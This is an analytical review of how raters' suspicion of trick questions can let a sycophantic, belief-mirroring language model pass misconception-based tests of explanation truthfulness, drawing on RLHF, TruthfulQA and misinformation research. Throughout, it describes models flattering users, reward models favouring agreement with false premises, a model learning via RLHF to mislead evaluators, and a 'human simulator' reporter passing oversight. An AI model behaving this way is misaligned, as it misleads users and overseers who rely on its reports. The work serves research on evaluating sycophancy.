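# Trick-question awareness as a confound in misconception-based tests of explanations

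## What does a misconception-based explanation test measure?

A misconception-based explanation test measures whether a machine's explanations match the facts or the beliefs of their readers. Researchers build these tests from questions that most people get wrong, such as whether humans use only ten percent of their brains. The machines are usually large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in fluent prose. The tests are part of research on sycophancy, the tendency of these models to agree with users and flatter them at the expense of accuracy.

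The worry behind these tests comes from how developers train the models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model or reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score highly. If people approve of explanations that agree with them, training will produce more such explanations. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains that a reward model can learn the rule "agreement is good" from comparisons in which people preferred the answer that matched their premise, and that optimizing against that reward can then amplify agreement with false premises. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports tests of five reward models on four sets of questions. When a model had favored the right answer, a user's suggestion of a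 wrong one changed its choice in 12 to 87 percent of cases.

### Why approval is not enough

Suppose a reader correctly believes that vigorous exercise can improve mental function, and likes a model's paragraph explaining why. The reader's approval doesn't show whether the model would have written an equally warm paragraph supporting a false belief if the reader had held one.

An explanation that supports the true answer could come from a truth-tracking explainer, which supports the true answer whatever the audience believes, or from a mirroring explainer, which supports whatever the audience believes. Their output is the same as long as the audience is right.

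Persuasiveness doesn't help to tell them apart either, because models can argue well for either side. *Beyond Detection* (2025) tested an automated fact-checker, ED2D. When its verdicts were correct, its explanations persuaded participants about as well as expert fact-checks from Snopes. When it misclassified a false claim as true, participants who read its explanation became more likely to believe and share the claim. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of 200 question-and-answer pairs and found that model-written arguments for and against an answer both shifted how plausible people found it, even on matters of common sense. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the better an explanation was at convincing users that an answer was right, the worse those users became at spotting wrong answers.

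So to tell the two systems apart, the researcher needs questions on which the audience is wrong. One example is the idea that people learn better when teaching matches their preferred "learning style", such as visual or auditory. Research does not support it, but *Dispelling the Myth* found that 93 percent of the general public endorsed it. When asked for an explanation, a truth-tracking explainer writes that matching lessons to a preferred style does not improve learning, while a mirroring explainer writes about why visual learners need diagrams.

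| Question | Audience's usual answer | True answer | Truth-tracking explainer supports | Mirroring explainer supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can vigorous exercise improve mental function? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do people learn better in their preferred learning style? | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The learning-styles question is a misconception item, a question that most of the intended audience gets wrong in the same way. The exercise question serves as a control. It is an ordinary item, a question to which the audience's usual answer is right.

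How well an item separates the systems depends on how many people hold the misconception. If everyone who rejects the myth holds the true view, then at 93 percent belief a perfect mirroring explainer that adapts to each reader would support the truth for 7 readers in 100, while a truth-tracking explainer would support it for all 100. Among educators, 76 percent endorsed the same myth, so the mirroring explainer would support the truth for 24 in 100. The ten-percent-of-the-brain myth separates the systems even less well. In a Brazilian survey that *Taking an educational psychology course improves neuroscience literacy* cites, 59 percent of respondents with college degrees believed it, so for that audience a mirroring explainer would support the truth for 41 in 100. If nobody believes the myth, the two systems are again indistinguishable.

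### Choosing the questions

In a full test, the researcher chooses items, finds out what the audience believes about each, obtains explanations, collects ratings, and compares the explanations with the audience's beliefs and with the truth.

For the first step, many researchers borrow an existing set of questions, most often TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. They targeted what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model produces because people often write them. A model that imitates human text more closely therefore gets such questions wrong more often. They wrote questions that "some humans would answer falsely", tested them on GPT-3, then a leading model, and removed those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. Using what they had learned, they wrote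 another 380 without testing them on the model. Each question comes with sets of true and false answers and a source.

Lin and colleagues also checked that the difficulty came from the misconceptions and not from odd phrasing. They changed one to three words in some of the questions, which kept the form but turned each one into a plain trivia or common-sense question. A de-tricked twin is a near copy of a trick question, edited in this way so that the plain answer is correct. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the twins and generally worse on the originals, as expected if the larger models had learned the popular falsehoods.

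The 2021 scores are now of historical interest only. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave true answers to 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for a human participant.

This set is useful for studying persuasion because it already includes false answers that are plausible enough to argue for. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) gives this reason for using it in debates between a model defending the truth and a model defending a falsehood. *Safetywashing* (2024) calls the set's use common in experiments on truthfulness and deception.

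But Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to test models, and a falsehood that "some humans" believe may not be one that "most of the audience" believes. They did not measure how many people believe each falsehood. The 94 percent figure doesn't tell us either, since it comes from one person who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. Some categories hardly concern belief. An appendix to *TruthfulQA* sets apart fiction, proverbs, subjective questions, and myths and fairytales as very unlikely to fool people. A question about what ugly ducklings become when they grow up may mislead a model, but few adults have false beliefs about ducks. A TruthfulQA question therefore counts as a misconception item only once someone has shown that the audience being tested gets it wrong.

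### Establishing what the audience believes

A myth can be well known without being widely believed by the people or models being tested. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) compared human answers from an earlier study of 50 well-known popular psychology myths with those of four language models. The human belief rates were 63 and 51 percent, while the models, asked neutrally, endorsed between 8 and 24 percent of the myths. With a human average near one half, there may be many famous myths that most people do not believe. A list that works reasonably well for people may also contain almost no misconceptions held by a language model, which matters because researchers often use models as cheap stand-ins for human raters.

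The safest way to find out what participants believe is to ask them. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) measured each participant's misconceptions before and after a conversation with an AI tutor or a textbook reading, so the researchers knew what each person had believed at the start. The drawback is that a questionnaire full of myths reveals what the study is about. Mixing in ordinary items makes this less obvious. *The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* describes a survey that did this for its own purposes, presenting six myths and eight general assertions about the brain in random order.

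### Explanations and ratings

Researchers can obtain the explanations in two ways. To classify a particular system, they tell it what the reader believes, or let it infer this, and record which side it takes. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) does this with both incorrect and correct user beliefs. The correct ones serve as the reference condition, much as ordinary items do. To learn what raters reward, researchers instead have one explanation written for each side and ask people or a preference model to choose between them.

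User ratings are of little help in answering this question unless they concern the misconception items themselves. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model several sets of instructions and repeatedly challenged its TruthfulQA answers. Under this pressure, the model scored 81.9 percent when told to put accuracy first and 8.7 percent when told to agree with and validate the user above all. Users rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying, but in other tasks, where they discussed policies such as a four-day workweek or got feedback on emails they had written. These ratings show that people may dislike a blunt assistant. It is still unclear whether the same people would reward a false explanation of a factual matter.

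### An early test and a successor

For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions: about 75 from TruthfulQA, about 50 from a podcast on health and diet myths, and the rest generated by GPT-4 and checked by one of the researchers. In each case, a user states the misconception and asks for a comment. The candidate replies were a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right.", a fuller correction with reasons, and a persuasive paragraph agreeing with the user that the researchers selected from 4,096 attempts.

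The preference model behind the assistant Claude 2 scored the flattering paragraph above the bare correction 95 percent of the time, but this compared a polished paragraph with a single short sentence. In the fairer comparison, with the fuller correction, the model usually scored the truthful reply higher, but on the hardest group of misconceptions it scored the flattering one higher 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers, five for each pair and with no access to fact-checking, also tended to prefer the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

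The human part of the study measures whether outsiders can tell a good argument for a truth from a good argument for a falsehood, so it bears only indirectly on mirroring. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the crowd-workers were not the people who held the misconception. The researchers also didn't ask the crowd-workers what they believed. Instead, they ranked the misconceptions by the probability Claude 2 gave to each being true, which is a weak proxy for human belief. Claude 2 gave 76 percent of the misconceptions less than a one-percent chance of being true, and the learning-styles claim, which nearly everyone in the public sample endorsed, fell in the third-easiest of eight groups.

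The set also contains no true claims as controls, so a rater who always picked the reply that contradicted the user would have looked perfectly truthful without knowing any of the facts.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a successor to that work, supplies part of what was missing. It reanalyzes three large collections of human preferences, using a language model to grade whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The score is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the reply that agreed more with the claim, minus the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

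| Users' claims | HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | Chatbot Arena (public votes) | Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues had found in HH-RLHF, the first of these collections, that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Splitting the data by whether the user was right shows that much of this preference appears where agreeing was correct, so that part isn't evidence of mirroring. Where the user was wrong, the results differ between collections, and the Chatbot Arena figure is large enough to take seriously. The labels are rough, though, because three grading models agreed only moderately on which replies were inappropriately agreeable. The analysis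 also covers the claims users made, while the raters' own beliefs remain unknown.

### The assumption underneath

Even with measured beliefs, ordinary items and well-matched explanations, the test depends on participants still holding the misconception when they take it. A participant's unprompted belief is the answer they would give if they did not suspect a trick. Their working belief is what they actually expect during the test, after any suspicion or recognition. The researcher chooses items based on unprompted beliefs, but the ratings depend on working beliefs. If participants have dropped the misconception without the researcher noticing, an explanation that agrees with what they believe is now true, and an explainer that mirrors its audience looks like one that tracks the truth.

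This can happen in three ways. A participant who has just met several questions with surprising answers may become suspicious and reject the obvious answer to the next one without knowing the right one. A person or a model may guess the true answer from a habit of phrasing, such as starting with "No", without knowing anything about the subject. The audience may also have already seen the questions and their answers before the test. This is a particular danger with language models, because they learn from text on the web and TruthfulQA has been public since 2021.

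## What does suspicion of a trick do to the link between belief and truth?

A rater who believes that people learn better in their preferred learning style may still answer "no" when asked whether they do, if she has just seen four questions whose obvious answers were wrong. This is a reversal, in which a rater rejects her first answer because the question looks like a trick, without knowing the right answer.

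One such rater does little harm, but the test fails if enough raters reverse on enough questions. The simple model below shows how much reversal that takes. It is an illustration, not a result from a published study, and it uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

### A model for two-answer questions

Let a be the share of yes-or-no questions on which a rater's unprompted belief is right, and let r be the probability that she reverses it. Assume for now that r is the same whether her first answer was right or wrong, since a rater who only suspects a trick can't tell which it was.

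Her working belief can be right in two ways. Either her first answer was right and she kept it, which happens on a share a(1 − r) of the items, or it was wrong and she reversed it, which happens on a share (1 − a)r. Together:

share right = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a + r(1 − 2a)

The term 1 − 2a is positive when a is below one half and negative when a is above it, so reversal raises the share for people who are usually wrong and lowers it for people who are usually right. At r = 0.5 the share is one half whatever a is, the same as if the rater had answered by tossing a coin.

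A correlation expresses the link between belief and truth on a scale from −1, where belief is always the opposite of the truth, to +1, where it always matches. Score each "yes" as +1 and each "no" as −1. Suppose that the true answer is "yes" on half of the items, and that raters err equally often on the "yes" items and the "no" items. Belief and truth then both average zero, and their correlation is simply the average of their product. The product is +1 on the share a of items where the unprompted belief is right and −1 on the rest, which gives a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1. Reversal flips the sign of the belief with probability r, so it multiplies this average by (1 − r) − r, or 1 − 2r:

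correlation = (2a − 1)(1 − 2r)

If a is below one half and r is above it, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. An audience that is usually wrong at first and usually reverses its judgment therefore ends up with beliefs that tend to match the truth.

The condition about "yes" and "no" matters in practice because a list that states every myth as a claim has "no" as the true answer to every item. The correlation between belief and truth is then undefined because the truth doesn't vary, though the formula for the share still holds.

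### A set made only of misconception items

Suppose that every item is a strong misconception, with a = 0.1.

| Probability of reversal (r) | Working belief is right on | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% of items | −0.80 |
| 0.5 | 50% of items | 0 |
| 0.9 | 82% of items | +0.64 |

A mirroring explainer that has adapted to this audience supports the true answer as often as the audience expects that answer. It would support the truth on 10 percent of the items if the raters were unsuspecting, and the researcher would catch it easily. With raters who reverse their answers nine times in ten, it supports the truth on 82 percent. A researcher who expects about 10 percent from a mirroring explainer and nearly 100 percent from a truth-tracking one will pass it as truth-tracking.

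Reversal does the most damage to the items that would otherwise work best. Among the public, 93 percent believe the learning-styles myth, so a = 0.07. If 90 percent of people reverse their answers, the share who answer correctly rises from 7 to 84 percent. For the ten-percent-of-the-brain myth among Brazilian graduates, a = 0.41, and the same rate of reversal raises the share only from 41 to 57 percent.

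### What ordinary items add

Under blanket suspicion, raters reverse equally often on misconception items and ordinary ones. If ordinary items with a = 0.9 replace half of the set, then at r = 0.9 raters are right on 82 percent of the misconception items but only 18 percent of the ordinary ones, because they reverse correct answers as often as wrong ones. Overall they are right half the time, as they would be without suspicion.

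The average of a over the whole set is one half, so 2a − 1 is zero and the correlation is zero for every value of r. A mirroring explainer supports the truth on half of the items and a truth-tracking explainer supports it on all of them, so the test still separates the two.

In research on fake news, blanket suspicion has looked like skill. The Bad News Game is an online game meant to teach players to spot misinformation. An early study showed participants 18 false tweets and 3 true ones, and reported that playing the game lowered belief in the false ones. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, repeated the experiment with 353 students, 24 false tweets and 8 true ones, using Tetris as a comparison. Among those who played the Bad News Game, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for the false tweets and 0.51 for the true ones. The players became more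 inclined to call tweets false, but their ability to tell true from false didn't measurably improve.

The study could have missed a modest improvement in discernment. The researchers estimated that they had only about an even chance of detecting the effect of a game that lowered belief in false tweets without changing belief in true ones. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, cites a later meta-analysis in which this kind of training improved discernment overall. But belief in true tweets clearly fell, and a study that used only false tweets would not have detected this.

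In *The news we use*, Webster, Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 881 psychological studies of fake news and found that 36 percent showed participants only false items, while another 36 percent used equal numbers of true and false items. They point out that when all the items are false, an apparent gain in detection could be a general rise in skepticism.

Skepticism about news differs slightly from reversal, because a skeptical reader who already disbelieves a true headline keeps disbelieving it, while a reader who reverses would start to believe it. The two have the same effect when the item is a popular myth stated as a claim. Graham and colleagues describe the worst case for their field as a set in which people initially believe the false tweets and doubt the true ones, because skepticism alone would then look like an improvement. A set of misconception items has much the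 same structure.

### How much balance is enough?

Including a few ordinary items gives only partial protection. If three quarters of the items are misconception items, matching the share of false tweets in Graham and colleagues' experiment, then a averages 0.3, and blanket suspicion at r = 0.9 makes the working belief right on 66 percent of all items.

Equal numbers of misconception and ordinary items may not be enough either, because the audience has to be right about as often as it is wrong. If the misconceptions are weak, the audience might be right on 40 percent of those items (a = 0.4) and 90 percent of the ordinary ones (a = 0.9), which averages to 65 percent. A mirroring explainer would then support the truth on 65 percent of the items with unsuspecting raters and on 38 percent with suspicious ones, so its score would still depend on whether raters suspect a trick.

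Balancing a test between ordinary and misconception items may also make people less suspicious. Orchinik (2024), in *Adaptive Intuitions in Complex Media Environments Shape Belief in Misinformation*, randomly assigned participants to a mostly true or a mostly false news feed. Participants made more errors, and made them faster, on whichever type of headline was rarer, and after many false headlines they were more likely to reject a true one. *Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports the same pattern in a large experiment and in a replication that paid participants for performance. People seem to learn what proportion of the items is false and let it guide their first impressions. If a test has equal numbers of ordinary and misconception items, they have no imbalance to learn.

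Participants may still arrive suspicious. In *FakeNewsLab* (2021), an online test with equal numbers of true and false news items, participants marked 60 percent of the items as false. In the model, this matters little as long as the suspicion applies equally to true and false items.

### Selective recognition

Raters may not suspect all items equally. Suppose something makes the misconception items stand out, such as a famous topic, a loaded phrasing or a half-remembered answer, and raters reverse on 90 percent of these items but only 10 percent of the ordinary ones. This selective recognition restores the 82 percent.

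| Half misconception items, half ordinary items | Right on misconception items | Right on ordinary items | Right overall | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reversal | 10% | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Blanket suspicion (r = 0.9 on both) | 82% | 18% | 50% | 0 |
| Selective recognition (r = 0.9 and 0.1) | 82% | 82% | 82% | +0.64 |

For this set, the overall share right is 0.5 + 0.4 × (r on misconception items − r on ordinary items), where r is the rate at which raters reverse, so only the difference between the two rates matters. Raters who reverse on 60 percent of misconception items and 20 percent of ordinary ones are right on 66 percent of the whole set. Balance therefore protects a test against raters who are equally suspicious of every item, but not against those who can recognize the misconception items. Adding more ordinary items won't help if raters can tell which ones they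 are.

A rater who picks out the misconceptions this reliably does, in a sense, know something, because recognizing that the popular answer is a myth is enough to get a two-answer question right. But the test fails whether or not this counts as knowledge, since it depends on raters who believe the myth. It would fail just as badly with raters who had studied the subject and abandoned the myth for good reasons.

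The difference in rates could also arise without any telltale wording. If raters keep the answers they feel surest of, and feel surer of everyday facts than of myths, they will reverse their answers more often on the myths. The evidence from news doesn't support the first assumption. Graham and colleagues found that the game lowered ratings most for tweets that players had initially thought true, and less for those they had been unsure about, although higher ratings could also fall further.

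### A wrong verdict on the explainer

A researcher can misread the 82 percent in two ways. In one case, the explainer has adapted to suspicious raters by saying what they now expect. What they expect happens to be true, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the explainer tracks the truth.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes a similar problem. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, and a component called the reporter answers people's questions about what happened there. One possible reporter, the direct translator, reports what the AI itself has worked out. Another, the human simulator, gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. The two agree whenever the person watching would be right, much as truth-tracking and mirroring explainers do.

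Christiano and colleagues consider separating them by having a trusted person tamper with the vault in ways that fool onlookers and then label what really happened. These staged cases serve as misconception items, since the onlookers are wrong and someone knows the truth. But a reporter could pass this test by simulating a better-informed onlooker who checks for every weakness the person might have exploited. That reporter would match the direct translator on all the staged cases and fail only later, when the AI tampers with the cameras by a method that no human understands.

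The better-informed onlooker has to understand the vault to defeat a misconception test, but a suspicious rater only has to say the opposite of what she thinks. Suspicion could also mislead developers who use *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a method that trains a model under oversight of varying quality so that it learns what an ideal evaluator would want. If they mistook the raters' 82 percent for expertise, they would overrate the quality of their oversight.

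The explainer's behavior after passing the test depends on how it adapted. If it infers each reader's belief from the conversation, it will return to the popular error with readers who don't suspect a trick, and support the truth on 10 percent of misconception questions. If its training taught it to contradict the obvious answer, it will also do so on ordinary questions and could be right on as few as 18 percent of them.

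There is some evidence that training can adapt explanations to their raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a model trained with an imperfect reward, which it could earn by persuading evaluators, learned to persuade them even when it was wrong. When the researchers instead rewarded the model only for correct answers, its explanations on a question-answering task were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

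It is less clear how much of a model's agreeableness comes from its raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that sycophancy often increases after preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, at successive stages of training and found that most of their sycophancy was present before preference training. By then, all three already scored high on a measure of how much they give in to users who push for a wrong answer. Preference training lowered that score for SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 percentage points for OLMo 3. On agreement with users' opinions, it added 7.2 points for Tülu 3, mainly on philosophical topics, and nothing for SmolLM3.

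These results make it unsafe to assume that a model will adapt to a group of suspicious raters, but they don't rule it out. *From Preference Data to Personalization* concludes that the pressure to agree in preference data is local, and that its size and direction depend partly on how the annotation was set up. A rating task full of trick questions could therefore affect that pressure. A model can also adapt without further training if a reader tells it that the question looks like a trick.

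### A wrong verdict on the raters

If the explainer hasn't adapted, the researcher misjudges the raters. The explainer still supports the popular error on 90 percent of the misconception items, but the suspicious raters, given one explanation for each side, choose the true one 82 percent of the time. The researcher mistakes their suspicion for good judgment, and perhaps concludes that their approval is a safe signal to train on.

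If the same people suspect a trick in every item, they would choose the true explanation on only 18 percent of ordinary items. Outside the test, when they don't suspect a trick, they would choose it on 10 percent of misconception items. A preference model trained on their test choices would learn to favor whichever explanation contradicts common opinion.

Recording which side each explanation took is enough to tell these two mistakes apart, because an explainer mostly argues for the truth if it has adapted and for the myth if it hasn't. It is much harder to tell an explainer that has adapted from one that really tracks the truth, because on these items they usually argue for the same side.

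### Where the model is too simple

Many questions have more than two possible answers. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia may suspect a trick and reject Sydney, but still has to choose between Canberra, Melbourne and Perth. If there are k possible answers, and raters who reject their own answer pick at random among the others, the share of raters who answer correctly becomes a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r/(k − 1). With a = 0.1 and r = 0.9, that share is 82 percent for two answers but 28 percent for four. As the number of answers grows without limit, it falls towards 1 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent who would have been right without suspicion.

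This protection disappears when raters compare two explanations, one for the popular answer and one for the true answer. A rater who rejects the argument for Sydney is left with only the argument for Canberra, so the two-answer formula applies again.

Raters also differ in r, but because the share of correct answers rises linearly with r, a group's average score depends only on its average r. If half of the raters never reverse and half always do, the group gets 50 percent of the misconception items right, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. But the trusting half gets 10 percent right and the suspicious half 90 percent, so an explainer that adapts to each reader would appear to flatter the trusting raters and tell the suspicious ones the truth.

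Majority votes exaggerate the effect of suspicion. If five suspicious raters each have an 82 percent chance of being right, independently, their majority is right 96 percent of the time. Without suspicion, each has a 10 percent chance, and the majority is right less than 1 percent of the time.

Finally, r may rise during a session. Unkelbach (2007) proposes in *Reversing the Truth Effect* that people treat easily processed statements as true because they have learned that ease and truth usually go together. They would learn the opposite from a run of misconception items. In Graham and colleagues' experiment, even the participants who played Tetris were slightly more inclined to answer "false" the second time they rated the tweets, perhaps because they had noticed how many were false.

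If r climbs steadily from 0 to 0.9 over a set of misconception items, the working belief is right 10 percent of the time at the start, 82 percent at the end, and 46 percent on average. The audience would seem from that average to half know the subject, although it has only learned to distrust the questions.

Suspicion may not last long. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation mostly lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones in the United States and Poland. They asked again a week later in the United States, and the effects had gone. A belief survey held a week before or after the test could therefore miss the suspicion that shaped the ratings.

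## Do people answer differently when they suspect a trick or guess the study's purpose?

None of the experiments described here found anything close to the model's worst cases, in which raters reversed nine answers out of ten. Participants who were told that some questions were misleading mostly kept the answers they would have given anyway, and they usually suspected sound questions as often as misleading ones. But people could pick out the misleading questions when they knew the right answers, and could partly do so when the wrong answer was a tempting shortcut in a puzzle.

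### The Moses and Switzerland questions

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It differs from a misconception because people who fall for it usually know the relevant fact but fail to use it. But the question is a real trick question, so researchers can use it to study what happens when people become warier.

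Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, tried to make people warier by printing questions in a hard-to-read font. They reasoned that people take ease of reading as a sign of familiarity and don't look closely at what seems familiar. A difficult font should therefore make people less willing to trust the first answer that comes to mind.

Thirty-two undergraduates answered two questions. The first was a plain question about which country is known for its chocolate, banks, cuckoo clocks and pocket knives, and the second was the Moses question. The instructions warned everyone, whichever font they got, that some questions might be ill-formed, and asked them to write "can't say" in such cases. The example was a question about why President Gerald Ford had to resign, which he never did.

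| Answer | Easy font (17 people) | Hard font (15 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "Two" to the Moses question (wrong) | 88% | 53% |
| "Can't say" to the Moses question (right) | 6% | 40% |
| "Switzerland" to the plain question (right) | 88% | 53% |

The hard font improved answers to the trick question and worsened answers to the plain one just as much. Of the 15 people who read the plain question in the hard font, four named some other country and three wrote "don't know". If the easy-font group shows what people would normally have answered, about 40 percent of those with the obvious answer in mind abandoned it on each question. Blanket suspicion would produce this pattern. Song and Schwarz point out that closer attention alone can't explain it, because attention shouldn't make anyone worse at a plain question.

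With groups this small, one person changes a percentage by six or seven points. A second experiment, with 60 undergraduates, gave weaker results. It replaced the Moses question with one that asked what swallowed Joshua, though the man in the story was Jonah. The hard-to-read font cut the wrong answers, "whale" or "fish", from 47 to 23 percent. Correct answers to the Switzerland question fell from 63 to 50 percent. That difference could easily be chance, but the drop was statistically significant when Song and Schwarz combined the two experiments.

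Later work casts doubt on the font effect. Much of it uses the Cognitive Reflection Test, three math problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. A well-known experiment with 40 Princeton students had found higher scores when the test was hard to read. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, with more than 7,300 people in all. The average score was 1.43 out of 3 in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read font.

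Meyer and colleagues also put the Moses question to 539 people waiting for a fireworks display in Boston. In the normal font 69 percent answered "two", compared with 66 percent in the hard-to-read font. Unlike the original experiments, this one didn't include a warning about ill-formed questions or a question about Switzerland. A hard-to-read font might matter only to people already looking for tricks. But the original experiments were so small that their result may have been luck.

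Besides the evidence from fonts, research on attention also supports the case for blanket suspicion. Earlier studies had found that the Moses illusion shrinks when something draws attention to the critical word. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996), in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, argue that this happened because people's response criterion shifted, so that they needed less evidence before calling a question distorted. On this account, participants became readier to object without getting better at telling distorted questions from sound ones, two changes that signal detection analysis measures separately.

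An explicit warning also did surprisingly little to prevent the error. In Song and Schwarz's first experiment, 15 of the 17 people who saw the easy-to-read font answered "two" to the Moses question just after reading a worked example of a trick question. They cite earlier studies in which warnings, and even direct requests to look for distortions, failed to remove the illusion.

People can also keep trusting undistorted questions when trick questions are common. For *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (2025), Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys gave 100 people 20 trivia questions, half of them distorted, such as one about who found the glass slipper that Snow White left at the ball. Participants answered 92 percent of the undistorted questions correctly, and 91 percent in a second experiment, so suspicion could have made them abandon a correct answer on at most 8 or 9 percent of those questions. However,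 the researchers had chosen questions that most people could answer, and someone who is sure of an answer has little reason to give it up.

Beucler and colleagues also found that people who fell for a distorted question were less confident than they were on the plain ones, even when they had to answer quickly while doing a second mental task. They seem to partly notice the mismatch between Moses and Noah. Someone who sincerely believes a myth has no competing fact in memory to lower their confidence, so this result may not carry over to misconception items.

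### Trap questions used as attention checks

Researchers who recruit people online often include a trap question to catch those who aren't reading. A typical one appears to ask which sports the participant plays and offers a long list. The instructions above it say to ignore the list, choose "other" and type "I read the instructions".

Hauser and Schwarz (2015), in *It's a Trap! Instructional Manipulation Checks Prompt Systematic Thinking on "Tricky" Tasks*, suspected that a trap question changes how people approach the next task. They ran two online studies in which half of the participants saw the trap question before the main task and half saw it after. The main task was the Cognitive Reflection Test in the first study and a set of probability problems in the second. In both studies, participants who saw the trap question first did better on the main task. Wadley (2015), in *Online survey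 researchers should be cautious with trick questions*, quotes Hauser's explanation that participants think harder to avoid being tricked again.

Better scores on these tasks suggest that people thought harder rather than just reversing the obvious answer, because someone who rejects "100 minutes" still has to calculate "five minutes." Thinking harder helps less with a misconception, because a person who believes in learning styles can't work out by reasoning alone that the research doesn't support the idea. The tasks also included only problems whose obvious answer is wrong, so the studies couldn't show whether a trick question makes people do worse on straightforward ones.

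Two later papers looked for the same effect on ordinary survey questions and found almost nothing. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, ran two surveys with about 1,200 online workers, placing the trap question either first or last. The surveys tested twelve well-known effects of question design. For example, 49 percent of participants said that the government should provide housing when that option came first, but only 36 percent did when it came second. If a trap question makes people more careful or less trusting, such effects should change. Only one of the twelve did, and the statistical evidence for that change was borderline. The surveys had an 82 to 98 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a smaller one.

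One of the twelve questions was a trick that asked for opinions on a nonexistent "Data Sharing Act." Participants guessed what the act was from the preceding question. Forty-seven percent favored it after a question about Google giving users control of their data, compared with 9 percent after a question about the government collecting private emails. People who had seen a trap question a few minutes earlier relied on this context about as much as people who hadn't.

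Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested 816 American workers on a 24-item scale about helpful behavior in the workplace. In the first study, some participants found instructions such as "select number two" among the items. In the second, some answered a full trap question before the scale. On the seven-point scale, the average was 5.64 with the checks and 5.54 without them in the first study, and 5.33 with them and 5.29 without them in the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

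Hauser and colleagues conjecture that a trap question affects only tasks that already look tricky and have a right answer. They say this still needs testing, but it fits the results so far. Scoring an explanation for clarity is like answering an ordinary survey, but deciding which of two explanations is correct is more like solving a puzzle, so an earlier trap question is more likely to affect it.

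If noticing a trap does change how people answer, researchers can't remove the effect by excluding participants who fail the check. Kung and colleagues point out that the careful participants are the ones who notice the trap, and researchers keep their answers. They add that Hauser and Schwarz found the same effect whether or not participants were familiar with such checks, so hiring experienced crowd-workers wouldn't avoid it either.

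### Can people tell which questions are misleading?

Even a balanced test fails if people can pick out the misleading questions. In *Can People Identify "Deceptive" or "Misleading" Items that Tend to Produce Mostly Wrong Answers?*, Koriat (2017) ran five experiments to test whether they can. His deceptive items are questions that most participants get wrong, which makes them misconception items, although they concern things like the lengths of lines and the positions of cities rather than popular myths.

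In the first experiment, 20 students saw pairs of irregular lines and pairs of shapes, and judged which line was longer or which shape was larger. In an earlier study, people had averaged 82 percent correct on some of these pairs and only 25 percent on others. Koriat warned the students that most people had chosen wrongly on some pairs and asked them to identify those pairs. In the second experiment, he told a new group that exactly half the pairs were deceptive.

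The third experiment used 40 geography questions about pairs of cities, such as whether Toronto or Venice lies farther north. Fifty students answered the questions, then saw them again with a warning and said which ones most people would get wrong. In the fourth experiment, another 23 students did the same with the geography questions, but Koriat first showed them the correct answer to each one.

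The fifth used 20 puzzles. Ten, including the three from the Cognitive Reflection Test, had a tempting quick answer that was wrong. In another of these ten, a frog climbs two meters up a well each day and slides back one meter each night, and the question is how long it takes to get out. The other ten puzzles needed some computation but had no tempting wrong answer. Participants had 20 seconds to judge whether most people would get each puzzle wrong.

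| Experiment | Misleading items called deceptive | Ordinary items called deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lines and shapes | 53% | 51% |
| 2. Lines and shapes, told that half are deceptive | 51% | 49% |
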